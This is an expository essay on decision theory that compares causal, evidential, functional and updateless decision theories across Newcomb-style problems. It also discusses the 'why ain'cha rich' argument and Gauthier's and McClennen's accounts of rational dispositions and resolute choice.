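# Judging Decision Theories by How Well Their Users Do in Expectation

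## Decision theories and the problems on which they disagree

A decision theory is a rule for determining which of an agent's options are rational to choose, given the agent's beliefs and values. The leading theories nearly always agree on everyday choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella or which of two jobs to take. They disagree in a few kinds of cases, most of which involve somebody who has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction. Philosophers have argued over these cases since 1969 and still do not agree on which theory is right.

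One proposal is that the right decision theory is the one whose users can expect to do best, judged before anyone knows how events will turn out. An agent is a user of a theory if she makes the choices it recommends.

### Expected utility

The standard measure of how well an agent does in expectation is expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. An act's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that the outcome comes about if the agent performs the act.

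The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing raises his utility by 100 and that the effort of studying lowers it by 10, whether or not he passes. He has an 80% chance of passing if he studies and a 30% chance if he doesn't. Studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, so he should study.

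One option dominates another when it gives a better result in every state of the world. The student might use dominance reasoning to argue that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. The argument fails because studying makes passing more likely, so he can't treat the result as settled before he decides. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about cases where an act tends to go along with a good state of the world without causing it.

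In symbols, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Most of the trouble lies in the small word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the theories they compare as rival ways of filling it in.

### Four theories

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" is ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that the agent does a. Users of EDT choose the act that would be the best news to learn they had done. An act's expected utility therefore depends on what the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

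Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss does nothing to the second. The philosopher David Lewis gave a version of CDT in 1981 that makes the difference exact. List the hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does now. Then

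EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

The probability of each K is the same whichever act she is considering, so an act gets no credit for being a good sign.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Users of FDT regard a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best results, counting every place where someone runs or predicts the function. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, so will the other, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares, who give this example, call the relation subjunctive dependence, and they think it holds between an agent and anyone who has an accurate model of how she decides. So when a user of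 FDT imagines choosing differently, she also imagines the prediction being different. They acknowledge that the theory still lacks a general method for working out which things depend on a decision function in this way, and they take the pattern of dependence as given in each problem.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post by Wei Dai (2009) on the online forum LessWrong. A policy is a complete plan that gives an act for every situation an agent might observe. Users of UDT find the policy with the highest expected utility under their prior, which is the set of probabilities they hold before any of the evidence in question arrives. They then do what that policy assigns to their situation, without re-ranking the policies based on what they have learned since.

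LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates why one might rank whole policies rather than single acts. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her $10 or $20, but she gets nothing if she would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent who works out each answer separately may take the $10, because she expects that she would have said "$10" had the coin landed the other way. An agent who compares complete plans sees that answering "$20" either way is best.

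FDT and UDT are similar. Yudkowsky and Soares note in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT ranks policies, as UDT does, and in their equations a user of FDT does not update her probabilities on what she observes. The two theories differ in how their users work out what follows from a choice. FDT uses CDT's method but applies it to the decision function instead of the physical act, whereas UDT conditions on the choice, much as EDT does.

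### Five problems

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969; the name comes from William Newcomb, the physicist who thought of it. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with a record of being right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind, and has left box B empty if she predicted otherwise. (Dollars stand in for utility here and in the other problems.)

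Users of CDT take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change whether the million is there, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. Users of EDT take one, since one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there. Users of FDT and UDT also take one. FDT users see the prediction as depending on the same function that produces their choice, and UDT users consider one-boxing the better plan.

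The averages are easy to work out. One-boxers find the million 99% of the time and nothing otherwise:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Two-boxers find a full box only when the predictor slips:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The predictor need not be nearly this accurate for one-boxers to do better on average. Suppose she predicts both kinds of agent with the same accuracy, q. One-boxers average q × $1,000,000, and two-boxers average (1 − q) × $1,001,000 + q × $1,000, which comes to $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. One-boxers therefore average more whenever q is greater than 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 50.05%. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. Decision theorists disagree about what these averages prove about rationality.

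The smoking lesion problem looks like Newcomb's problem, but most people's intuitions favor the opposite theory. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Users of CDT smoke, because smoking does no harm. On the standard account, users of EDT refrain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. If the correlation between lesion and smoking is tight enough, their expected payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. Users of FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke here, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of how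 they decide.

The average amounts that each theory's users receive would differ from those two sums. Suppose that half the users of every theory have the lesion, whatever they choose. Then half of each group survives, and refrainers average $500,000 while smokers average $501,000. So the expected utility that a theory's users calculate for an act can differ from the average they receive.

This is the least trustworthy of the five problems. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion presumably works by producing a desire to smoke, so an agent who notices the desire already has the bad news, and smoking gives no further evidence of the lesion. Agents who follow a version of EDT built on this reply smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the usual version of the case is unfair to EDT, because smoking and the lesion would not be correlated in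 a population of EDT users who all refrain. They recommend that philosophers stop using the case. UDT's verdict is also less clear here than in the other problems, and plausibly depends on the same point, since UDT users weigh consequences by conditioning.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If both are full, users of CDT take both and get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. This time users of EDT do the same, because once they can see the million, leaving the $1,000 is no longer evidence of anything good. Users of FDT and UDT take only box B.

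Comparing policies shows their reason. An agent can take one box or two if it sees box B full, and one or two if it sees it empty, which makes four policies. Their average payoffs with a predictor who is right 99% of the time are as follows.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take box B only | Take box B only | $990,000 |
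| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B only | $10,010 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because that is what the predictor tries to foresee. Users of CDT and EDT follow the third policy, and 99 times in 100 they find the box empty.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named for the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but is less artificial. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent is lying. Being left to die counts as a loss of $1,000,000. Once in the city, users of CDT and EDT see nothing to gain by paying. They can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. Users of FDT and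 UDT pay. If the driver misreads each kind of agent 1% of the time, those who would pay lose $10,990 on average and those who would not lose $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between the first and third policies in the table. Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent with two full boxes should take both, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can consistently hold both views. One might still say that gratitude and promise-keeping partly explain why people feel the hitchhiker should pay.

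Counterfactual mugging is the hardest of the five to accept. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Nesov stipulates that the deal will never recur and that paying will change nothing else. The agent did not know of the game before the toss, so she could not have committed to paying in advance.

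Users of CDT and EDT refuse, because they know that the coin landed tails and that paying on tails costs $100 and gains them nothing. Users of UDT pay, because the policy of paying looked better from the prior, and users of FDT do the same on the formulation that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. However, Omega may make its prediction by simulating the agent, and the usual verdicts assume that she does not take seriously the possibility that she is the simulation. If she does, users of CDT and EDT can end up paying as well, according to LessWrong.

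| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain (standard telling) | Smoke | Unclear |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

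### Judging an act and judging a theory

Philosophers use the Latin phrase ex ante, "from before", for an assessment made from the prior. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility under the prior. Paying is ex ante optimal in counterfactual mugging. It is correct to value paying at $4,950 in expectation before the toss, and also correct to count it as a loss of $100 after the coin lands tails.

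Act-level and theory-level evaluation disagree in a similar way on all the problems with a predictor. Act-level evaluation compares how well each act does in the agent's situation as it stands. If the agent can see that the box is full, taking both boxes does better by $1,000. Theory-level evaluation compares how well each theory's users do, including the effect that using the theory has on the situations they meet. By that measure, a theory whose users leave the $1,000 is ahead by more than $979,000.

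Both sides can accept both sets of figures. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, a critic of FDT, grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nearly everyone who takes one transparent box leaves with a million and that most of those who take both leave with $1,000, but he maintains that taking both is the rational choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accommodate the averages in the original problem by holding that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, and still irrational to one-box when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares find that division strange. They ask on what grounds another theory could be the correct account of rationality if users of one theory reliably get more of what they want.

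Evaluating a theory also requires more inputs than evaluating an act. In the smoking lesion, the averages favoured smoking only on the assumption that the lesion is equally common among the users of every theory. In counterfactual mugging, the result depends entirely on assessing the plan from before the coin toss. To score each theory, an evaluator has to specify which agents count as its users, which problems they will meet and how often, and whose probabilities to use.

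## The argument that the better theory makes its users richer

Defenders of EDT have used the average payoffs in Newcomb's problem against CDT since the 1970s. Their argument is named after a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" David Lewis defended the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He thought they had a good reply but admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject it.

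### The premises

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, defend the argument. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, who rejects it, sets out their version step by step. In slightly different words:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
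4. CDT therefore commits its users to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

Both sides accept the first two steps, since the averages of $990,000 and $11,000 follow from the description of the problem. They disagree about whether doing better on average is a sign that a theory is right. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a cautious version of this link from Christopher Meacham, who wrote in 2010 that if we expect one theory's users to be generally richer than another's, we appear to have "a prima facie reason to favor the first theory over the second". Other considerations can outweigh a prima facie reason, and a win in a single problem would not be enough to show that a theory's users are generally richer.

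Stronger versions of the link risk begging the question. One such version is that an option is rational if and only if the people who choose it get the most on average. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that this average is the option's expected utility as EDT defines it, so a user of CDT has no reason to accept the claim. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: one-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is that they choose rationally. Two-boxers then have to give a better explanation.

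### Rewards for irrationality

Lewis's explanation is that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". When the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. He quotes Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if someone predicts behavior very well and pays richly for predicted irrationality, irrational people will end up with the money. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because she pays before the agent chooses and the choice does not cause the payment.

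James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, retold Newcomb's problem in 1999 in a way that makes this reply more vivid. On Monday a psychologist stops the agent on her way to the bank and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted she would accept. If her account is empty on Monday, refusing the bill would leave her with nothing, so it's hard to accuse her of passing up a million by taking it. Joyce's reply to the taunt is that the million was never available to the two-boxers who left with $1,000.

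In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed calls this the opportunity defence and argues that some philosophers are not entitled to it. In a Frankfurt case, an agent does something of her own accord, but a bystander would have made her do it had she been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers think the bystander deprives her of any alternative, and Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees cannot use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers who think she keeps her alternatives can ignore this argument.

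Lewis hoped to show that his reply was common ground, so that even one-boxers would have to admit that a predictor could enrich the irrational, but he decided that he couldn't. If the predictor instead announces that she will leave the million for whoever makes the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, then once the agent believes her, making that choice becomes excellent evidence that the million is there. The choice is therefore rational by EDT's standard.

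The probabilities make the contradiction plain. One-boxing is irrational for a user of EDT only if

P(million | one box) < P(million | both boxes) + 0.001,

where 0.001 is the sure $1,000 as a fraction of the million. But if one-boxing is the choice that the predictor has promised to reward, the probability on the left is close to 1 and the one on the right is close to 0. Supposing that two-boxing is the irrational choice leads to the same trouble in reverse.

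In Newcomb's problem, users of CDT know as they choose that the million will go to those who make what they consider the wrong choice. Users of EDT can never be in that position, so they can keep treating the million as a sign that they chose well, and two-boxers can keep denying it. Lewis called this a standoff.

### Equal opportunities

Wells tries to break the standoff with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer, but nobody would infer that they chose well, because the agents know their own eye color and each blue-eyed one-boxer left $1,000 behind. Users of EDT would take both boxes, since they know the color of their eyes. Now suppose that the predictor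 in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan and rewards people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. Wells thinks these one-boxers are also richer because they get better opportunities.

Schwarz makes a similar point with a dinner party. The host offers a five-star menu to guests with a record of endorsing CDT, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to guests with a record of endorsing EDT. The CDT users eat better, but that isn't evidence for CDT. Because the host rewards guests for their theory, not for what they choose at dinner, a defender of the argument could dismiss the example as an unfair problem. That objection is harder to make against a predictor who responds only to what people choose.

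Wells concludes that we may infer rationality from wealth only if the agents we compare had an equal opportunity to succeed, meaning that their results don't reflect systematic differences in the circumstances in which they decided. A circumstance, for Wells, is one of the causal hypotheses K in Lewis's version of CDT. The agent can't control which hypothesis is true, so Wells thinks that which one is true should not count for or against her decision. One-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem don't have an equal opportunity, because one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

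One-boxers can accept that a fair comparison needs equal opportunities but reject this account of what makes them equal. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Erica says that two people face the same choice if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. By that test, she and Chloe had the same opportunity, and Erica did better with it. Chloe brings up Fred, who could see a million dollars in one transparent box and still left the $1,000 in the other. Erica had played the same game but had seen an empty box, and she ended up with less than Fred. She still agrees that he chose badly. She replies that Fred had different evidence, so he faced a different choice.

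The demand therefore doesn't settle anything by itself. Users of CDT want to hold fixed whatever the agent's choice does not cause, which includes the contents of the box. Users of EDT want to hold fixed only what the choice gives no evidence about, so the contents can vary. Greene compares the two positions to experiments with different controls. Anyone who insists on either set of controls has already taken a side on Newcomb's problem.

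Equalizing opportunities in the causal sense is also harder than it sounds. In another of Gallow's games, the agent opens a black door or a white door, and a predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 behind the door she expects the agent not to open. Someone who always opens the black door makes $20 on average. If the money stayed where it was, someone who always opened the white door would have made $80 on average. But the predictor would then be wrong about this second person 80% of the time, so the comparison gives the two people equal opportunities only by making one of them predictable and the other not. The same thing happens if we imagine a one-boxer facing the boxes that the predictor filled for a two-boxer.

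Chloe eventually gives up on equal opportunities and proposes to judge people by how much wealth their choices create. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the two-boxer finds an average of $101,000 on the table and takes all of it, while the one-boxer finds an average of $901,000 and wastes $1,000. This measure gives two-boxers a principled answer to the taunt, but it can also favor an option whose takers do worse on average. Suppose that envelope Y holds $20, and that envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y and nothing otherwise. People who take X get $10 on average and people who take Y get $20, yet Chloe has to recommend X. Taking X wastes only $10 on average, whereas taking Y wastes $70, because X holds an average of $90 for people who take Y. Erica is understandably not persuaded.

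### Cases in which users of EDT end up poorer

Some causal decision theorists have instead used this argument against evidential decision theory. Frank Arntzenius published the first well-known attempt in 2008, and Wells works through its numbers. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet on the Yankees, risking $2 to win $1, or on the Red Sox, risking $1 to win $2. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet.

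If the predictor has announced that the bettor will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet pays $1. If she has announced that the bettor will lose, the Red Sox bet loses $1 and the Yankees bet loses $2. Users of EDT therefore bet on the Red Sox whatever they hear. Since the Red Sox lose nine games in ten, these bettors lose an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, users of CDT ignore the announcement, bet on the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

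Ahmed and Price reply that the example is "subtly incoherent". Wells explains that Arntzenius mixes the agent's points of view before and after the announcement. Before it, she expects to do worse by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT does not yet recommend that bet. After it, EDT does recommend the bet, but she now correctly expects to do better by making it. Among people who have heard that they will win, those who backed the Red Sox get $1 more than the others, and the same is true among people who have heard that they will lose.

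This is a reasonable defense, but it resembles the causalist reply that evidentialists reject in Newcomb's problem. Causalists also sort people into groups and point out that two-boxers do better within each group. However, the bettors know which group they are in, while the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the box.

Wells accepts the reply to Arntzenius and builds a case meant to avoid it. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box and sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the check and she expects the agent to take it for free. She turns it off if the box holds the invoice and she expects the agent to pay the $3,000. Otherwise she tosses another coin to decide. The agent can look at the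 light before choosing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking.

A user of EDT who trusts the predictor completely pays for the box whether the light is on or off. When the light is on, paying means that the predictor must have expected her to pay, so the box must hold the check and she gains $3,000 for certain. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-in-three chance that it holds the invoice, and she gains about $2,667 on average. When the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 if she pays, and she is certain to lose $4,000 if she takes the box for free.

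But before looking, she can see that paying $3,000 for the box would lose her $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Users of CDT take the box for free whatever the light shows, so they have no reason to pay the fee, and they gain $1,000 on average. The coin determined the contents of everyone's box, so unequal opportunities, in Wells's sense, don't explain the difference.

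In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which his claim is true. He constructs four problems from the example and argues that users of EDT do at least as well as users of CDT in each. He says the two agents don't face the same choice at the first stage, because they have different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson finds this a strange complaint from someone who defends the original taunt. In Newcomb's problem, too, the two agents have different beliefs, since the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and the one-boxer expects it to be full. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the taunt fails in the case it was designed for.

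Weatherson also gives a case in which the agents' beliefs about their own choices are not an issue. An agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted her strategy but has not seen the coin. He hears what she says and tries to guess how the coin landed. If he has learned nothing, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are as follows.

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
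|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, everyone says "Up". On tails, users of EDT say "Down", expecting the demon to have predicted it and to guess tails, which pays them 44. Saying "Up" would pay an average of 34, because the demon would have predicted that too and would guess at random. So users of EDT get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Users of Gallow's version of CDT add up what each option would pay across the possible predictions, and they say "Up" on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from them, and they average 127.

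But users of EDT would do better if the 400 in the table were less than 60. That payoff is possible only on heads, where users of both theories say the same thing, so it is irrelevant to the choice on which they differ. Weatherson thinks that, for almost any two theories, each does better than the other in some problems, and he doesn't take this case to refute EDT. He also thinks that users of EDT, who claim to judge an act by what to expect from here on, can't consistently appeal to which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. He leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT may do so.

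### The ostrich case

Lewis's second complaint about EDT is that its users manage the news. They do things because it would be pleasant to learn that they had done them, like an ostrich that puts its head in the sand. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree, but think Newcomb's problem is a poor illustration because users of FDT also take one box, for other reasons. They side with Ahmed against Wells and offer a simpler case.

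Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will free their captive, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. John first spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will be red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

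Paying can't affect the coin, so users of CDT and FDT keep their money. Users of EDT compare how likely torture is if they pay with how likely it is if they don't. If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light makes torture 90% likely. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it earlier. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, and torture is about 86.7% likely. John cares far more about avoiding torture than about keeping a dollar, so he pays if he uses EDT.

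Among a thousand captives who never pay, 500 face torture, and the group sees 1,000 red lights, 900 of them before torture. Among a thousand who pay, 500 also face torture, but the group sees 1,090 red lights, 945 of them (about 86.7%) before torture. Paying adds 45 red lights among the people who will be tortured and 45 among those who will go free. It costs each captive $1.09 on average and doesn't spare anyone from torture.

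The argument depends on an assumption about self-locating belief. Some philosophers hold that evidence about when or where one is should not change one's beliefs about what the world is like. On their view, John learns only that a red light flashes at least once, so torture is equally likely whether or not he pays, and he keeps his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein remove this dependence by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first flash is bright and the second dim or the other way round. No two flashes then look the same, and the 86.7% and 90% figures hold on all the major views about self-locating belief. Defenders of EDT also can't reply, as some do to the smoking lesion, that John's desires already give him the relevant evidence, because what matters here is what he actually does.

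Isaacs and Levinstein then turn Ahmed and Price's argument against EDT. Everyone can see that people who don't pay do better on average, so EDT commits its users to the option that foreseeably does worse. An evidentialist might answer, as in the baseball case, that we should look only at what people know when they choose. For someone looking at a red light, paying does go with a lower chance of torture. But that answer sounds much worse here than in the baseball case, where bettors who followed EDT's advice at least won more or lost less than others who had heard the same announcement.

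### Which agents, and in what circumstances

In several of these problems, which choice comes out ahead depends on how we group the agents.

| Problem | Agents compared | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Everyone who plays | One-boxers, by $979,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | People with the same amount in box B | Two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Baseball bets | Everyone who bets | Those who back the Yankees, by $1.40 a game |
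| Baseball bets | People who heard the same announcement | Those who back the Red Sox, by $1 |
| Torture | All captives | Those who don't pay, by $1.09 |
| Torture | Captives at a moment when they see red | Those who pay, 86.7% against 90% |

The taunt does not include a rule for choosing between the rows. Someone who always compares all players will favor one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but must give up EDT because of the torture case. She must also leave the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full, which users of EDT refuse to do. Someone who compares only people with the same evidence can keep EDT but must say that paying is the better choice for John.

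Meacham's premise is about which users are richer in general, so it also requires a range of problems. Each time they play Newcomb's game, users of EDT take one box and gain $979,000 over users of CDT, who take two. Each time they play Wells's, they fall $2,000 behind. If people met only these two problems, and met them equally often, users of EDT would be far richer overall. They would be poorer if Wells's problem were more than about 490 times as common.

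## Defining the best theory as the one whose users do best

The argument from riches treats wealth as a sign that a theory's users choose rationally. Anyone with another standard of rationality can reply that the sign is misleading. A few philosophers instead hold that a theory is right because its users can expect to do best. They have to say at what point in her life an agent should form this expectation, and their proposals differ mostly in how they answer.

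### The best disposition to have

The philosopher David Gauthier gave a definition of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In the passage that Greene quotes, Gauthier says that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. He called this "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions". He also held that acting on a rational disposition is rational, which his critics dispute.

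Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people can have good reason to keep agreements. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) explains the idea with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbor's a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, so once he has helped her, she will gain nothing by helping him. He is a good judge of sincerity and will help only if she sincerely assures him that she will return the favor.

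If she always does whatever is best for her from then on, she knows she won't return the help. She can't sincerely say that she will, so both harvest alone. A farmer disposed to honor such assurances gets the help and comes out ahead even after repaying it.

In 1994 Gauthier applied his definition to ways of deliberating. He held that a way of deliberating is rational if and only if using it does the most to make the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and the acts it makes possible. The farmer's assurance, for example, is an act that her way of deliberating makes possible.

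Gauthier accepts what this implies for a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar will put $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account at midnight if he believes she intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at reading intentions, and he pays for the intention alone, so by morning she has nothing to gain by drinking the toxin. Kavka thought drinking it could not be rational, but Gauthier thinks she should drink it, because a rational person can't form the intention unless she expects to have good reason to carry it out.

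Gauthier's 1986 proposal doesn't settle what an agent should do in Newcomb's problem. Greene restates it as the rule that if the plan with the highest expected utility at one time, t0, includes doing A at a later time, t1, the agent should do A at t1. Gauthier doesn't say when t0 is, and the answer to Newcomb's problem depends on it. Suppose that the predictor studies the agent on Friday and she faces the boxes on Monday. If t0 is Thursday, the best plan is to take one box, because having that plan will affect what the predictor finds. If t0 is Saturday, she can no longer influence the prediction, so the best plan is to take both.

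Gauthier himself came to question how far an earlier point of view should govern a later choice. He had once held that a plan worth adopting was worth carrying out, even after things had gone badly. By 1994 he had added the condition that the agent must still be better off carrying out the plan than if she had never committed herself to anything.

The condition makes most threats irrational. Suppose the farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless her neighbor helps maintain it. If he ignores her, carrying out the threat leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. Under Gauthier's later rule, she shouldn't carry it out, and if she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

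It also rules out some assurances that look worthwhile in advance. In one of Gauthier's examples, joint harvesting is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, and working alone is worth 5. An unconditional assurance would get her the neighbor's help, so she can expect

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4.

But if she is unlucky, she would have been better off giving no assurance, so under the later rule she would break it. She can sincerely offer only to return his help if she is lucky. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to the neighbor, who gets 9 by working alone, so he declines and she ends up with 5.

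Gauthier recovers some of this loss by letting the agent commit to a general policy of giving assurances or making threats. She can then honor an assurance that has turned out badly, provided the policy as a whole still leaves her better off than having none. She still can't make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one whose failure would harm her more than the whole policy could benefit her. He concludes that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that an agent's life will go best as judged from every point in time.

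### Resolving in advance

The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice supplies the missing date. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he describes agents who work out the best plan, resolve to follow it, and later do so. Greene compares the resolution to an anchor, because when the agent later chooses, she still judges the plan from the moment she made the resolution. If a resolute chooser hears about Newcomb's game before the predictor studies her, she resolves to take one box and will probably find the million in it.

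In the usual version, however, the agent learns of the prediction only when she is facing the boxes. She has had no chance to make a resolution, so she takes both boxes, as a user of CDT would. Greene points out that any theory requiring an actual commitment can fail this way. The same thing happens in counterfactual mugging, where the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

McClennen also had to answer critics who thought such resolutions were impossible to keep. On their view, an agent can resolve to follow a plan, but when the time comes she will choose whatever then looks best, as if she had never planned. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, reads him as recommending only plans that the agent can defend both when she makes them and when she carries them out. Planning saves resources that she values at both times, so her later self has a reason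 to cooperate. This answer is plausible for someone trying to finish a long project, but less convincing in Newcomb's problem, because once the predictor has filled the box, keeping the resolution saves the agent nothing and costs her $1,000. Bermúdez (2010) describes the difficulty more generally, saying that resolute choice looks compelling from one perspective but the agent has to act from another.

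### Scoring complete policies by initial credences

In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) replaces the actual commitment with a hypothetical one. He proposes that agents do what they would have bound themselves to do if they could have.

He starts with a case that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each offer takes half as long as the last, so he finishes in two minutes. Eve gets 1/2 a unit of utility from the first piece, 1/4 from the second, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so users of CDT and EDT who treat each choice as independent of the others accept every piece. They finish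 with 1 − 10 = −9. Someone who took the first hundred pieces and then stopped would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his colleagues attribute Eve's trouble to her inability to bind herself to a plan, not to the theories, since a user of either theory who could bind herself would stop in time. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her success there doesn't excuse the theory's advice to people who lack those options.

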